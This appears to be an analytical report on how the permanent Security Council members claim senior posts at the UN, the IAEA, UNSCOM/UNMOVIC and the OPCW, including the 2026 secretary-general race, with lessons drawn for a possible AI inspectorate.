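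No permanent member has a reason to give up its post first, because it would lose the post at once and get nothing in return. The other four would keep theirs, and some other government would probably try to claim the vacancy. Thant Myint-U observed that the impression that the big powers control the Secretariat encourages other governments to push for posts of their own. He proposed that a large group of states, including many of the five, jointly and publicly pledge before the selection not to claim any post for their nationals. In 2016 he thought this might work because the United States, China and Russia did not seem attached to particular posts. The next decade gave little support to that hope, and in 2024 all three still had the posts allocated to them under Ban.

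Reserving several posts makes the organisation harder to reorganise. 1 for 8 Billion's *New Report Reveals Backroom Deals between Former Candidates and Powerful Countries* argues that a secretary-general who promises a set of appointments also freezes the existing structure. Merging two departments would leave one government without its post. Adding a department is easier than removing one, and both Waldheim and Guterres allegedly met a demand by creating a new post.

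The General Assembly could make such appointments more embarrassing, but its requirement that the secretary-general report on reserved posts lapsed after 2007. In 2023 the Assembly introduced an annual written update on how the UN appoints each of its executive heads. The NYU Center on International Cooperation hopes the update may help hold the secretary-general to account, but it describes procedures and does not oblige anyone to explain why a post has gone to a sixth Briton in a row.

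On the day the 2023 resolution was adopted, UNA-UK, the United Nations Association in Britain, wrote that permanent members had blocked "much stronger language" on reserved posts at the last minute. Its newsletter described Russia and China working amicably with Britain and the United States behind closed doors to protect their privileges. France largely stayed out of these meetings because the European Union negotiates on the subject as a bloc.

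UNA-UK co-founded the campaign behind *Backroom Deals*, so this is another account from the same circle of advocates. It also does not specify the wording that the permanent members removed. The adopted text restored the unqualified "exclusive preserve" sentence, so the permanent members evidently did not get everything they wanted, but it did not restore the bar on compatriots succeeding one another.

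Security Council Report, which does not campaign on the issue, describes similar resistance on other occasions. In 2016 some governments wanted the resolution appointing the new secretary-general to cover the selection of senior officials too, and wanted to negotiate it before the Council chose anyone. All the permanent members except Russia raised concerns that this could divide the membership, and the supporters dropped the idea. In 2025 the Assembly discussed changing the secretary-general's term of office, but the permanent members apparently found none of the proposals acceptable.

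### The race to succeed Guterres

The 2026 contest is the first in which candidates have had to answer publicly for the practice. 1 for 8 Billion asked them to endorse principles that include "independence from member states, including with respect to appointments to senior posts". By late June, four of the six candidates had endorsed them: Michelle Bachelet of Chile, María Fernanda Espinosa of Ecuador, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana. Macky Sall of Senegal and Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who heads the IAEA, had not, although Grossi called the principles "common sense" at a public hearing.

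The pledge is loosely worded. A secretary-general could appoint another French head of peacekeeping and say that the choice was independent, and no one could refute it. The pledge may be most useful earlier, as an excuse for a candidate who wants to turn down a demand. The 1 for 8 Billion campaign also presented the study in July to ambassadors from 27 small and mid-sized states that work together on reforming the Council's methods, hoping they would support candidates who resist. Their support would help somewhat, but none of those states has a veto.

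Polling began on 30 July, and Grynspan led by ten votes to one. After the sixth poll, on 16 October, none of the seven candidates then standing had the support of all five permanent members (Lederer, 2026, *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*). By the ninth, on 20 November, there were eight candidates, and at least two permanent members reportedly objected to each (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes*). The US ambassador, Mike Waltz, urged those without enough support to "step aside" (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution in race*).

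The tenth poll, on 30 November, did not settle the matter either. The Council does not publish the figures, but ABC News gives these results for the four leading candidates:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging | Pledge on appointments by late June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | 11 | 4 | 2 | yes |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 | not yet a candidate |
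| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett | 8 | 5 | 2 | yes |
| Rafael Grossi | 7 | 8 | 3 | no |

Only Grynspan has the nine votes needed, but she faces two vetoes, which the Lowy Institute reports are believed to be from the United States and Russia. *Nusseibeh gains ground but UN chief race remains deadlocked* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Nusseibeh cut her permanent-member opponents from three to one in ten days. She is now in roughly the position Annan was in on 10 December 1996, with one objection to overcome, though she is also one vote short of nine.

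It is unknown whether anyone has asked these candidates for posts, but Donaldson thinks it "highly likely", given past practice. The publicly known objections are about policy. Rodrigues Birkett lost support after describing Israel's actions in Gaza as "genocide", and US officials openly attacked Bachelet's position on reproductive rights. But a government bargaining for a post would be unlikely to say so. The Lowy Institute argues that the five permanent members want incompatible things from the job itself. If so, the promise of a department would not be enough to win them over. It also argues that whoever can prolong the wait "can set the price of ending it". A senior post could easily be among the demands.

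On 4 December, with less than four weeks of Guterres's term left, the Council still had no candidate to recommend. UN officials had been drawing up plans for an acting head or an extension of his term, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). The United States has reportedly ruled out an extension and signalled that it would resist an acting appointee. Some diplomats expect that a current under-secretary-general might take over as caretaker. That would raise the nationality question in a new form, because several of them come from the permanent members.

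The Assembly has bypassed the Council once before. In 1950, after a Soviet veto, it extended Trygve Lie's term by three years without a Council recommendation, and the Soviet government denounced the extension as illegal. If the Council instead lets the deadline pass and keeps polling, five of its ten elected members will change on 1 January. Grynspan would then have to rebuild part of her majority, and the five permanent members would still have their vetoes.

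## Nationality and the top posts of the International Atomic Energy Agency

Americans head the IAEA's management department and Russians head its nuclear energy department, much as American and French officials head departments at the UN. But by tradition, the inspectors' department is not headed by a national of the Security Council's five permanent members, which are also the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The US government has accepted that tradition and found other ways to protect its interests in the inspections.

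### The six departments

The IAEA secretariat has about 2,560 staff in six departments, each under a deputy director general (DDG), according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat*, a guide by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit. The Department of Safeguards carries out inspections and other checks, known as safeguards, that civilian nuclear material is not going into weapons. Each state declares its nuclear material and activities, and the department verifies that the declaration is correct and complete. Three of its divisions split inspections by region, and a separate office deals with Iran. More than 1,100 facilities are under safeguards. In 2010 the department employed about 730 people, including about 245 full-time inspectors.

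| Department | Work | Heads on record (with gaps) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | budget, staff, procurement, computing | Paul Jolles, Switzerland, all non-technical work until 1961; David Waller, United States, 1993–2011; Margaret Doane, United States, from 2021 |
| Nuclear Energy | advice on nuclear power and fuel | Yury Sokolov, Russia, in 2009; Alexander Bychkov, Russia, from 2011; Mikhail Chudakov, Russia, from 2015 |
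| Nuclear Safety and Security | safety standards, protection against theft and sabotage | Tomihiro Taniguchi, Japan, from 2001; Lydie Evrard, France, about 2023; Karine Herviou, France, from June 2025 |
| Technical Cooperation | equipment and training, mostly for developing countries | Ana Maria Cetto, Mexico, in 2009; Hua Liu, China, about 2023 |
| Nuclear Sciences and Applications | uses in medicine, farming and water management | Werner Burkart, Germany, in 2009; Najat Mokhtar, Morocco, about 2023 |
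| Safeguards | inspections | Olli Heinonen, Finland, 2005–2010; Herman Nackaerts, Belgium, from 2010; Massimo Aparo, Italy, about 2023 |

The 2009 names come from the US State Department's *New nuclear chief a 'once-a-decade' chance to shake up UN bureaucracy* (2009), a confidential cable that the US mission in Vienna sent to Washington that July and that WikiLeaks later obtained. Nationals of the Security Council's permanent members then headed two of the six departments. By June 2025 they headed four, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), which lists the six heads as Chinese, French, Italian, Moroccan, Russian and American.

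### How well the pattern holds

The American claim to the top management post is the best documented. Waller, a former US assistant secretary of energy, held it for 18 years, according to the University of Vienna. Doane came from the highest career post at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the IAEA's *Head of the Department of Management*. In 2009 Japanese diplomats told their American colleagues that they understood the job to be the "American seat".

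The exception is Jolles, a Swiss diplomat who ran the non-technical side in the agency's first years. The director general was then an American, and the United States could hardly have claimed the next job as well. Yukiya Amano of Japan applied similar reasoning when the Board of Governors elected him director general in July 2009. The IAEA had announced Taniguchi's appointment to the safety department in 2001, and Amano said Taniguchi would step down because "Japan is a modest country". American diplomats noted that no rule required this, and by October Amano expected Taniguchi to stay until the following summer.

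Russians have led the IAEA's nuclear energy department since at least 2009, with no known break. Bychkov had headed a Russian state research institute for reactors, according to the IAEA's *Alexander Bychkov*. Chudakov had been a senior manager at Russia's nuclear utility, according to SIEW's *Mikhail Chudakov*, a speaker's profile from an energy conference in Singapore. A Russian had also led an earlier department that covered both energy and safety, and when the IAEA split it, the energy half stayed under a Russian. The US mission expected Moscow to insist on keeping the post whether or not Sokolov wanted to stay.

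China's hold on technical cooperation is newer. No Chinese national was a DDG in 2009, but the Japanese knew that China wanted to return to that rank, and the Americans thought the Chinese official who ran the department's work in Asia was a strong candidate. Whether the Chinese government regards this particular department as its own is less clear than in Russia's case.

France seems to have acquired a claim to the safety and security post over the same period. In 2009 the US mission had heard rumours that France, which already had many technical staff in the field, might try for it. Herviou, who took over on 16 June 2025, came from the French nuclear safety authority, according to the IAEA's *Head of the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security*. She succeeded another Frenchwoman. The UN General Assembly's 1992 resolution discourages this kind of succession, but it is addressed to the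 UN Secretariat.

Britain had no DDG in 2009 or in 2025, so it is the one permanent member that the pattern does not fit.

Every head of the safeguards department in the table fits the tradition. The Deccan Herald reported that when Heinonen left in 2010, Amano chose Nackaerts, who had been Heinonen's deputy and had earlier run the European Commission's nuclear inspections. But the tradition, as the US mission put it, excludes nationals of "an NPT nuclear weapons state", a category that did not exist before governments agreed on the treaty in 1968. The tradition therefore cannot have governed appointments in the agency's first decade.

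Traditions of this kind can also have exceptions. The Board of Governors had an informal rule that no representative of a nuclear-weapon state could chair it. At the end of the 1970s the Board waived the rule for Bertrand Goldschmidt of France, who had been a leading figure there for some twenty years and was about to retire.

### Staff below the deputies

The permanent members' share of IAEA staff rises with rank. The figures below cover professional staff on the regular budget as of 1 June 2025, and the middle column includes the Deputy Directors General.

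| State | DDGs | Directors and above | All professional staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 9 | 98 |
| France | 1 | 6 | 69 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 3 | 61 |
| Russia | 1 | 2 | 44 |
| China | 1 | 4 | 39 |
| All five | 4 of 6 (67%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 311 of 1,136 (27%) |

A Russian heads a department, but only one other Russian serves at director level, so a reserved top post evidently does not bring a country many other senior posts. Austria, the host country, has 62 nationals on the professional staff but no directors.

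The United States and China could both argue that they have too few staff at the IAEA. The agency compares each region's staff with its share of the regular budget, in line with the Statute's reference to members' contributions. By that measure, North America was 31 people short in 2025 and the Far East was 52 short. Sixteen governments, including all five permanent members, also have arrangements to add junior staff at their own expense, and they paid for 57 junior officers over two years.

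### The bargain over the first director general

According to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (IAEA, 1997), many delegations expected the first director general to be a scientist from a neutral country, and the name most often mentioned was Harry Brynielsson, a Swede. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and then worked for the agency for more than two decades, so he knew many of the people involved.

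In June 1957 the US government told the Soviet side that it wanted Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman, as the IAEA's first director general. Cole was not a scientist, but he had chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, which had to approve American participation in the agency. His appointment was likely to bring the agency support in Congress during its first years. In this case a government used a top post to make membership more acceptable at home.

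The Soviet government wanted something in return. Fischer mentions "some haggling" over the posts it would get, and says the election of Pavel Winkler of Czechoslovakia as the Board's first chairman appears to have been part of the deal. The Soviet delegation put on record that it preferred a neutral candidate, but did not insist on a vote.

Cole proved independent. He criticised the many agreements under which Washington supplied nuclear aid directly to friendly countries, because they bypassed the IAEA. He also fought, unsuccessfully, the 1958 US decision to accept inspections by Euratom, the atomic energy community of six West European states, as a substitute for the IAEA's. Having an American in the top post may have reassured Congress, but Cole could not make his own government use the organisation.

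Heading the inspectors was not a very desirable job in 1957. The Board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for the safeguards division. The IAEA hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962, according to *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the same name. This slow start may be one reason no great power claimed the department early on.

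Member states pressed Cole to appoint their nationals almost from his first day, although the Statute leaves staff appointments to the director general. The Board also required him to consult it before appointing deputies and division directors. Governments therefore choose the director general and can also object to the director general's candidates for these posts.

When Cole's term ended in 1961, the Soviet government argued that it was a socialist's turn. It first proposed a three-person leadership under a Bulgarian, much like the one it wanted at the UN, and then backed Indonesia's ambassador. The General Conference instead confirmed Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist, by 46 votes to 16 with five abstentions. The Soviet delegate walked out and announced that he would not speak to Eklund or answer his letters.

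The hostility soon passed, and Moscow supported Eklund at each of his four reappointments. Rauf (2019), in *The IAEA*, attributes the choice of a neutral to the rivalry between the two superpowers. Eklund and another Swede, Hans Blix, ran the agency until 1997, so both rivals tolerated a neutral head for 36 years.

### What the American seat was worth

The July 2009 cable frankly describes what the United States had gained from the management post. Waller was the agency's second-in-command and usually took charge when the director general travelled. He gave the US mission insight into how the agency worked, and he explained and defended it to Congress. He had also been "highly successful" in bringing Americans into his department, where 24 worked, including two directors and five section heads.

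Waller's influence did not extend much further. Americans held one of the 24 management positions in safety and security. The diplomats complained that in recent years he had not always influenced programmes and staffing as Washington had hoped. They pointed out that the director general had the final say over appointments, down to programme managers. On this evidence, the post was much more useful for obtaining jobs and information than for exercising control.

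The same diplomats ranked the head of safeguards second only to the director general in importance for American aims on Iran, North Korea and Syria. They expected Amano to apply "less of a political filter" to investigations than his predecessor, Mohamed ElBaradei, so the department's decisions might in practice be final. They could not put an American in the post, and the cable does not suggest that they wanted to challenge the tradition.

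The US mission instead cultivated Heinonen, the Finn who held the post. It described its relationship with him as "close and constructive" and asked him whether he would stay beyond 2010. It advised Washington not to share its thinking about possible successors. An earlier cable had listed other key positions that were closed to Americans but where US interests required somebody competent. The US government evidently cared who held these posts even when it could not fill them with Americans.

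### Amano and the leaked cable of October 2009

Amano won the directorship after a record six rounds of balloting, according to Mining Weekly's *The secretive election of the world's top nuclear peacekeeper*. Over lunch with the Americans a week later, he credited his election to support from the United States, Australia and France. He thought American intervention with Argentina had been particularly decisive, according to another leaked cable, the US State Department's *IAEA/DG* (2009).

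In September Amano met the US ambassador, Glyn Davies, who reported the conversation on 16 October in the US State Department's *IAEA* (2009). Amano said he would have to make concessions to the G-77, the group of developing countries, which rightly expected him to be fair-minded and independent. But he also said he was "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", from senior appointments to the handling of Iran's alleged nuclear weapons programme.

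He then went through the posts, which he called a "jigsaw puzzle". He would keep Waller and Heinonen, and replace Sokolov with another Russian. For safety and security he wanted "a reliable person from a reliable country". At least one deputy had to come from a developing country. The cable comes closest to the agency's findings where it records Amano telling White House officials that he had spoken to Heinonen about whether to change how the agency wrote its reports on Iran and Syria.

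These are mostly Davies's paraphrases, and both men had reason to exaggerate. Amano owed the Americans a good deal and still wanted their help, while an ambassador likes to report that a new director general agrees with Washington. After the leak, Amano rejected suggestions of pro-American bias and called his investigation of Iran factual and objective, according to Fox News' *UN nuke chief attacks Iran's lack of cooperation*. He refused to comment directly on the cable.

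The appointments mostly went as Amano had said they would. Waller stayed until 2011 and Bychkov took over nuclear energy in February 2011, but Heinonen left in August 2010. Keeping a Russian in nuclear energy did not benefit Washington, so Amano was also following the existing distribution of posts. Nothing in the cables shows that he changed a finding at the Americans' request.

They show that the US government could discuss the choice of chief inspector, and the approach to Iran, with the man who would decide both. It had this access because it had helped to elect him. It did not need an American in the safeguards department to get it, and it does not seem to have relied on the American in the management department.

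Rauf, who worked on verification policy at the IAEA until 2011, gives another reason to doubt the value of a department. He wrote in 2019 that the deputies had lost authority to special assistants and coordinators in the director general's office, whose jobs lie outside the management structure that member states have approved. If he is right, the agency had drifted towards the arrangement that Dag Hammarskjöld and Kurt Waldheim used deliberately at the UN, when they let governments keep their departments but sent the sensitive work elsewhere.

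### Whom the IAEA inspects

The IAEA verifies nuclear activities mainly in states that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have volunteered some facilities for inspection but have no general duty to accept the checks that other treaty members accept. An American, Chinese or Russian deputy director general therefore rarely deals with a case about their own government, whereas an AI inspectorate would mainly inspect the United States and China.

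This makes the IAEA an easy test of reserved posts. Its American and Russian deputies have seldom had to choose between loyalty to their government and supporting a finding against it, so their long tenure is weak evidence that such officials would withstand the pressure. They may still face cases that matter a great deal to their governments, as the US mission's interest in Iran, North Korea and Syria shows.

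By contrast, the heads of safeguards Heinonen (Finland), Nackaerts (Belgium) and Aparo (Italy) each ran a department that inspected their own country. The tradition excludes nationals of the states with nuclear weapons, but it doesn't require the head to come from a country that is free from inspection.

Nationality also matters below the top posts. Under *The Agency's Inspectors*, model provisions that the IAEA's Board sent to the General Conference in 1961, the director general tells a state the name, nationality and grade of each inspector proposed for it, and consults the state further if it asks. The provisions are not mandatory and take legal effect only through an agreement that incorporates them.

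At the end of the 1960s, West Germany and Italy expected that they, along with Japan and Canada, would be inspected the most under the NPT. According to Fischer, both argued that this entitled them to a permanent seat on the Board of Governors, which Japan and Canada in effect already had. Italy led the campaign, and in 1970 the General Conference approved the gist of its proposal, which raised the number of seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology from five to nine. None of the four governments asked to head the safeguards department.

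## Senior posts in the Iraq weapons commissions and the chemical weapons inspectorate

By tradition, the IAEA keeps nationals of the five nuclear-weapon states out of its top inspection post. The UN chose differently in 1991 when it set up a separate body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to disarm Iraq after the Gulf War. The chairman came from a country that had not fought in the war, but his deputy was an American. UNSCOM later lost much of its standing because US intelligence had used its inspections. Borrowed staff and equipment had more to do with this than the American deputies did, so the case is weaker evidence than it seems against giving a great power the second post.

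### How UNSCOM got its chairman and deputy

Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991. Iraq had to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to check the declarations and supervise the destruction, while the IAEA's director general did the same for nuclear weapons with UNSCOM's help. Once the Council was satisfied, Iraq could sell its oil again.

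UN disarmament officials wanted a geographically balanced commission. Robert Gallucci, a State Department official who had helped draft the resolution, answered that balance might suit a group of overseers but not the people who had to do the work. According to Gallucci (1998), in *Yale-UN Oral History Project*, the US government put him forward as deputy executive chairman, and its first choice for chairman was Rolf Ekeus, a diplomat from neutral Sweden. Ekeus (1998), in *Yale-UN Oral History*, attributes his selection to his experience as chairman of the chemical weapons negotiations and to Sweden's small part in the war, which was limited to contributions such as a field hospital.

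Two more Americans followed Gallucci. *Michael H. Newlin of United States appointed Deputy Executive Chairman* (United Nations, 1992) dates Newlin's appointment to February 1992. Charles Duelfer came from a senior State Department post in 1993, according to *Interview with Charles A. Duelfer* (Sutterlin, 2000). Richard Butler, an Australian, succeeded Ekeus in 1997. Duelfer stayed until UNSCOM closed and was its acting chairman at the end.

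### What the deputy did

UNSCOM began with Ekeus, Gallucci, one UN official and a secretary. Gallucci had assumed that the US government would run things, but the Defense Department felt it had already contributed enough, so he begged for people. The State Department lent him a foreign service officer, and the US Army lent him a colonel, Doug Englund, who became chief of operations. The Energy Department lent some nuclear experts from the Livermore weapons laboratory, and bomb disposal experts came from private firms and from Germany.

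Gallucci's main contribution was probably the link to US intelligence. He knew that Iraq's nuclear declaration was false. Inspectors who visited only the declared sites would have found little. At first the American agencies wanted to question returning inspectors but not to tell them anything sensitive. Gallucci says it took two or three months to change the agencies' minds. It helped that the inspectors did not walk away when Iraqi guards blocked them and fired into the air. In September 1991 a team found Iraqi designs for a nuclear weapon, and the Iraqis then held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days. Gallucci and his colleagues never presented the intelligence link to the UN as a principle, because he thought many people there would find it unacceptable.

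A deputy without Gallucci's contacts could hardly have managed this so quickly. In a second *Yale-UN Oral History* interview, Ekeus (1998) recalled that early on he wrote to many governments asking what they knew about Iraq's weapons, and that only the United States replied in the first round. But Gallucci's career in the State Department seems to have mattered more than his nationality. An American who had spent twenty years at the UN would have known fewer of the right people. After he returned to the State Department in 1992, Gallucci remained useful to Ekeus as a contact there.

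The post did not guarantee American support. In the summer of 1992 Iraq refused to let inspectors into its Ministry of Agriculture, where they expected to find documents and missile parts. Ekeus and the Council's president drafted a warning of "serious consequences", but the US ambassador had the phrase removed. The Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz then told Ekeus that his government knew about the deletion and saw no reason to give way. Ekeus had to go to the White House, where the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, had not heard of the change and an embarrassed assistant admitted ordering it. By the time the United States threatened force, the inspectors had withdrawn under attack. When inspectors finally got in, the building was empty. Newlin, who had become deputy that February, plays no part in Ekeus's account of the crisis.

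### Staff on loan from governments

UNSCOM depended on staff lent by governments, which mostly kept paying their salaries. Ekeus gave expertise priority over geographical spread, and for some subjects he had little choice. Only the nuclear-weapon states, for example, had nuclear weapons designers. The missile experts came from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany. China refused to lend any, which Ekeus attributed to fear that its experts would eventually reveal secrets of its own programme.

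Each expert signed a contract to report only to the chairman and to take no instructions from their governments. Ekeus (2000), in *Yale-UN Oral History*, thought most of them kept to it, though he acknowledged that some might have talked. The contract could not remove an officer's reasons to stay on good terms with a government that pays their salary and decides on their next promotion.

Some of these borrowed people also held more sensitive jobs than the deputy's title suggests. To stop leaks to Iraq, Ekeus told only the mission planner and the operations officer which sites a team would visit, and the team itself didn't know until it was in the country. In the early months the chief of operations was Englund, the American colonel. Each team's leader wrote its conclusions, and members who disagreed were expected to put their dissent in the report.

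Ekeus listened to the permanent members' advice, but if one of them insisted on it, he told that member to get a joint decision from the Council. This worked as long as the members were reasonably united, but his successor had a much harder time.

### How US intelligence used the inspections

The Iraqi security forces that moved forbidden material to hide it from inspectors also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who listened in to find the weapons would therefore also learn how he was protected, which was very valuable to a government that wanted to overthrow him.

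The fullest account of the eavesdropping is a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999 by Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying*. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US marine, suggested that Israel supply scanners for inspectors to carry, and Ekeus approved the plan in 1996. The inspectors recorded Iraqi radio traffic and sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. UNSCOM had trouble getting the results, and in September 1996 Ekeus complained in a memo to the director of the CIA that it had been "denied access to the data", according to Gellman in *UNSCOM colluded with US*.

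In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping and replaced the portable scanners with automatic monitors that sent the intercepts by satellite to the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. US officials said that UNSCOM was worried about the safety of inspectors caught with scanners, while Ritter accused Washington of wanting full control. From then on the agency gave UNSCOM only partial transcripts, whereas the Israelis had given it complete ones. The officials maintained that they passed on everything relevant to disarmament, but UNSCOM could not check this. At one point its staff were so suspicious that the Americans invited them to the agency's headquarters to look at the raw material.

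The story broke on 6 January 1999, when Gellman reported that Secretary-General Kofi Annan was convinced that Washington had used UNSCOM to penetrate Saddam Hussein's security apparatus. Annan's office denied the report the same day. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) said that he had "only rumours" and that UNSCOM answered to the Security Council, not to him. The next day US officials confirmed the monitoring but called any extra information a bonus that had not changed the operation's purpose. Butler denied ever approving help to any government for its own ends.

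A more serious report followed in March. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians had also hidden antennas in UNSCOM's equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. They did so without UNSCOM's knowledge and for purposes unrelated to its mandate. Ekeus said he did not know whether anyone had run such an undercover operation, but that if so it was "stupid beyond belief", because it gave Russia and others a way to attack the commission.

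The Arms Control Association thought the January and February reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility, but UNSCOM's position was already desperate. Butler (2001), in *Yale-UN Oral History*, dates the decline to October 1997, when Russia abstained on an important resolution and Iraq concluded that the permanent members were no longer united. The inspectors left Iraq before the American and British air strikes of December 1998 and did not go back, so inspections had already stopped when the reports appeared. The affair made it very hard to argue that UNSCOM should resume them.

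### How much the deputy's nationality mattered

Washington chose people it trusted for the new arrangement of March 1998, the case in which Duelfer's nationality seems to matter most. It let only Duelfer and Butler, an Australian, see the intercepts, and cut out Ritter even though he was American. US officials had doubts about Ritter because of his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had passed secrets to Israel.

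Even if Duelfer had not been American, the United States would still have owned the monitors and the satellite link and controlled the decoding, and could still have withheld whatever it liked. The hidden antennas required only technicians with access to the equipment. If UNSCOM really did not know about them, having an American as second-in-command had not alerted it to what his government was doing.

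The deputy's nationality partly explains how UNSCOM's reliance on US intelligence began, since Gallucci built the link. Having an American deputy must also have made the charge of American control easier to believe, although the complaints that Ekeus and Butler recount were mostly about the inspectors' manners, Butler himself and the spying. But a deputy from another country would have needed the same intelligence, and at the start only the United States offered it.

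Russia also obtained a place near the top. Butler says Russia insisted that he take Russian staff into his own office to watch him, and that he accepted one. The appointment did not visibly change Russia's attitude. Its diplomats kept bringing him lists of things to do for Iraq and kept blaming UNSCOM for the crisis. Butler had quarrelled bitterly with them, so he is not a neutral witness, but Russia certainly opposed the commission in public.

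Butler also could not count on the United States to accept a finding it disliked. About halfway through his term he began to suspect that if he reported Iraq disarmed, Washington might reject the report because it wanted Saddam Hussein gone. Although the commission had had an American deputy for seven years, he still had to ask Bill Richardson, the US ambassador to the UN, whether the American government would abide by his conclusions. He wanted an assurance that he could give the Iraqis in private. Richardson authorised one at cabinet level, but the talks in Baghdad then broke down and Butler never delivered it.

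### What UNMOVIC changed

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) on 17 December 1999. *Resolution 1284 (1999)*, which established UNMOVIC, passed by eleven votes to none, and China, France and Russia were among the four members that abstained.

Annan first proposed Ekeus as chairman. China, France and Russia turned him down, and France then suggested Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, whom the United States and Britain gladly accepted, according to Disarmament Diplomacy. Ekeus and Blix are both Swedish, so the three governments evidently objected to Ekeus because of his years at UNSCOM, not his nationality.

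Blix set out his approach to staffing UNMOVIC in an organisational plan published that April (United Nations, 2000). Most staff would be UN employees, bound by Article 100's ban on taking instructions from governments. Government-paid experts could work there only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. For large inspections, UNMOVIC would draw on a list of outside specialists, but it would train them first and give them UN contracts. It would accept intelligence from governments but give none in return.

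The plan has no deputy chairman, which left no second post for the United States or anyone else to claim. A senior official would head each of the four divisions and the administrative service, and Blix would name one of these officials to stand in when he was away. When Blix left in 2003, Dimitri Perricos, a Greek who had headed planning and operations, became acting chairman, according to the University of Vienna.

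The permanent members instead got seats on an advisory board, the College of Commissioners. It had 16 members besides Blix, and the list that UNMOVIC published includes one national of each of the five. Blix chaired the College's meetings and had to consult it on his reports to the Council. Its members could therefore see and comment on the findings, but Blix remained responsible for the findings.

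| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | Rolf Ekeus (Sweden), then Richard Butler (Australia) | Hans Blix (Sweden) |
| Deputy | Robert Gallucci, Michael Newlin, Charles Duelfer (all United States) | none in the plan |
| Most staff | lent and paid by governments | UN employees |
| Funding | voluntary contributions and frozen Iraqi assets | a share of Iraq's oil revenue |
| Intelligence | exchanged with governments | received only |

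The new rules addressed the most damaging weakness, governments' control over people and equipment inside the commission. But they also had drawbacks. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by the time Blix wrote his plan, and those who remained on government contracts had to compete for the new jobs. The Arms Control Association worried about losing their experience, and noted that the resolution's drafters had removed a passage explicitly allowing UNMOVIC to hire them.

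The Washington Institute objected instead that the resolution gave the Council a much larger part in running the inspectorate and emphasized supervising the chairman over controlling Iraq. This objection has some merit. Individual governments lost much of their influence over the staff, but the governments on the Council gained some over the chairman. That is arguably still an improvement, since they have to exercise this influence together and more or less in the open.

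Iraq at first rejected the resolution and demanded an unconditional end to sanctions. It admitted UNMOVIC's inspectors only in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

### The chemical weapons inspectorate and Douma

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has checked compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. It is a closer parallel to an AI inspectorate than the Iraq commissions, because all five permanent members belong to the convention and must accept inspections themselves.

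The OPCW's second most senior official, the deputy director-general, has a powerful post, managing all six divisions of the secretariat and helping to manage verification, according to the OPCW's *Deputy Director-General*. In January 2019 Odette Melono of Cameroon took over from Hamid Ali Rao of India, and the OPCW (2019) described her as the fourth person to hold the post. At least two of the first four deputies therefore came from outside the five permanent members of the Security Council, so none of the five has held the post throughout.

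On 1 March 2019, six weeks after Melono arrived, the OPCW published its most disputed finding. Its fact-finding mission reported that attackers had used a toxic chemical containing chlorine in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The attack killed more than 40 people. Russia, Syria's ally, rejected the report. The director-general at the time, Fernando Arias, was Spanish, so neither of the two top officials came from a permanent member.

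Russia relied on dissent among OPCW staff to argue that the organisation had doctored its conclusions. According to The Moscow Times' *US Accuses Russia of Helping Syria Cover Up Chemical Weapons Attack* (2019), it cited two former employees who had leaked a document and an email. The US representative accused Russia of helping Syria to hide its use of banned weapons. In January 2020 Russia called an informal meeting of Security Council members, at which a former inspector, Ian Henderson, spoke by video. Al-Bab's *Russia steps up its campaign to discredit OPCW investigations* (2020) scornfully argues that Russia had ended up repeating the claims of conspiracy theorists.

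The charge closest to one about nationality comes from a government statement published by the OPCW (2020). The government complains that three United States officials briefed members of the fact-finding mission, and presents this as a sign of manipulation. But the officials were visitors, not OPCW managers. If the briefing took place as described, the problem was outside access, as at UNSCOM, and changing the nationality of the OPCW's own senior officials would not have prevented it.

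In its later criticism, Russia targeted the organisation's methods and legal powers. In January 2023 the OPCW issued a second report on Douma, based on the work of a newer team set up to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) called the team illegitimate and accused it of rearranging five-year-old material "in a version beneficial to Western countries". The Russian Mission to the UN was still alleging forgery after the Syrian government it had defended fell.

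Russia has also complained about its own place in the organisation. In a statement published by the OPCW (2023), it objected to attempts to "push it to the sidelines" and offered to contribute to all areas of the OPCW's work. A senior post might partly address that complaint. It seems much less likely that such a post would have persuaded Moscow to accept a finding against an ally, since having a Russian in Butler's office had not reconciled Moscow to UNSCOM.

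## Whether holding posts keeps great powers committed

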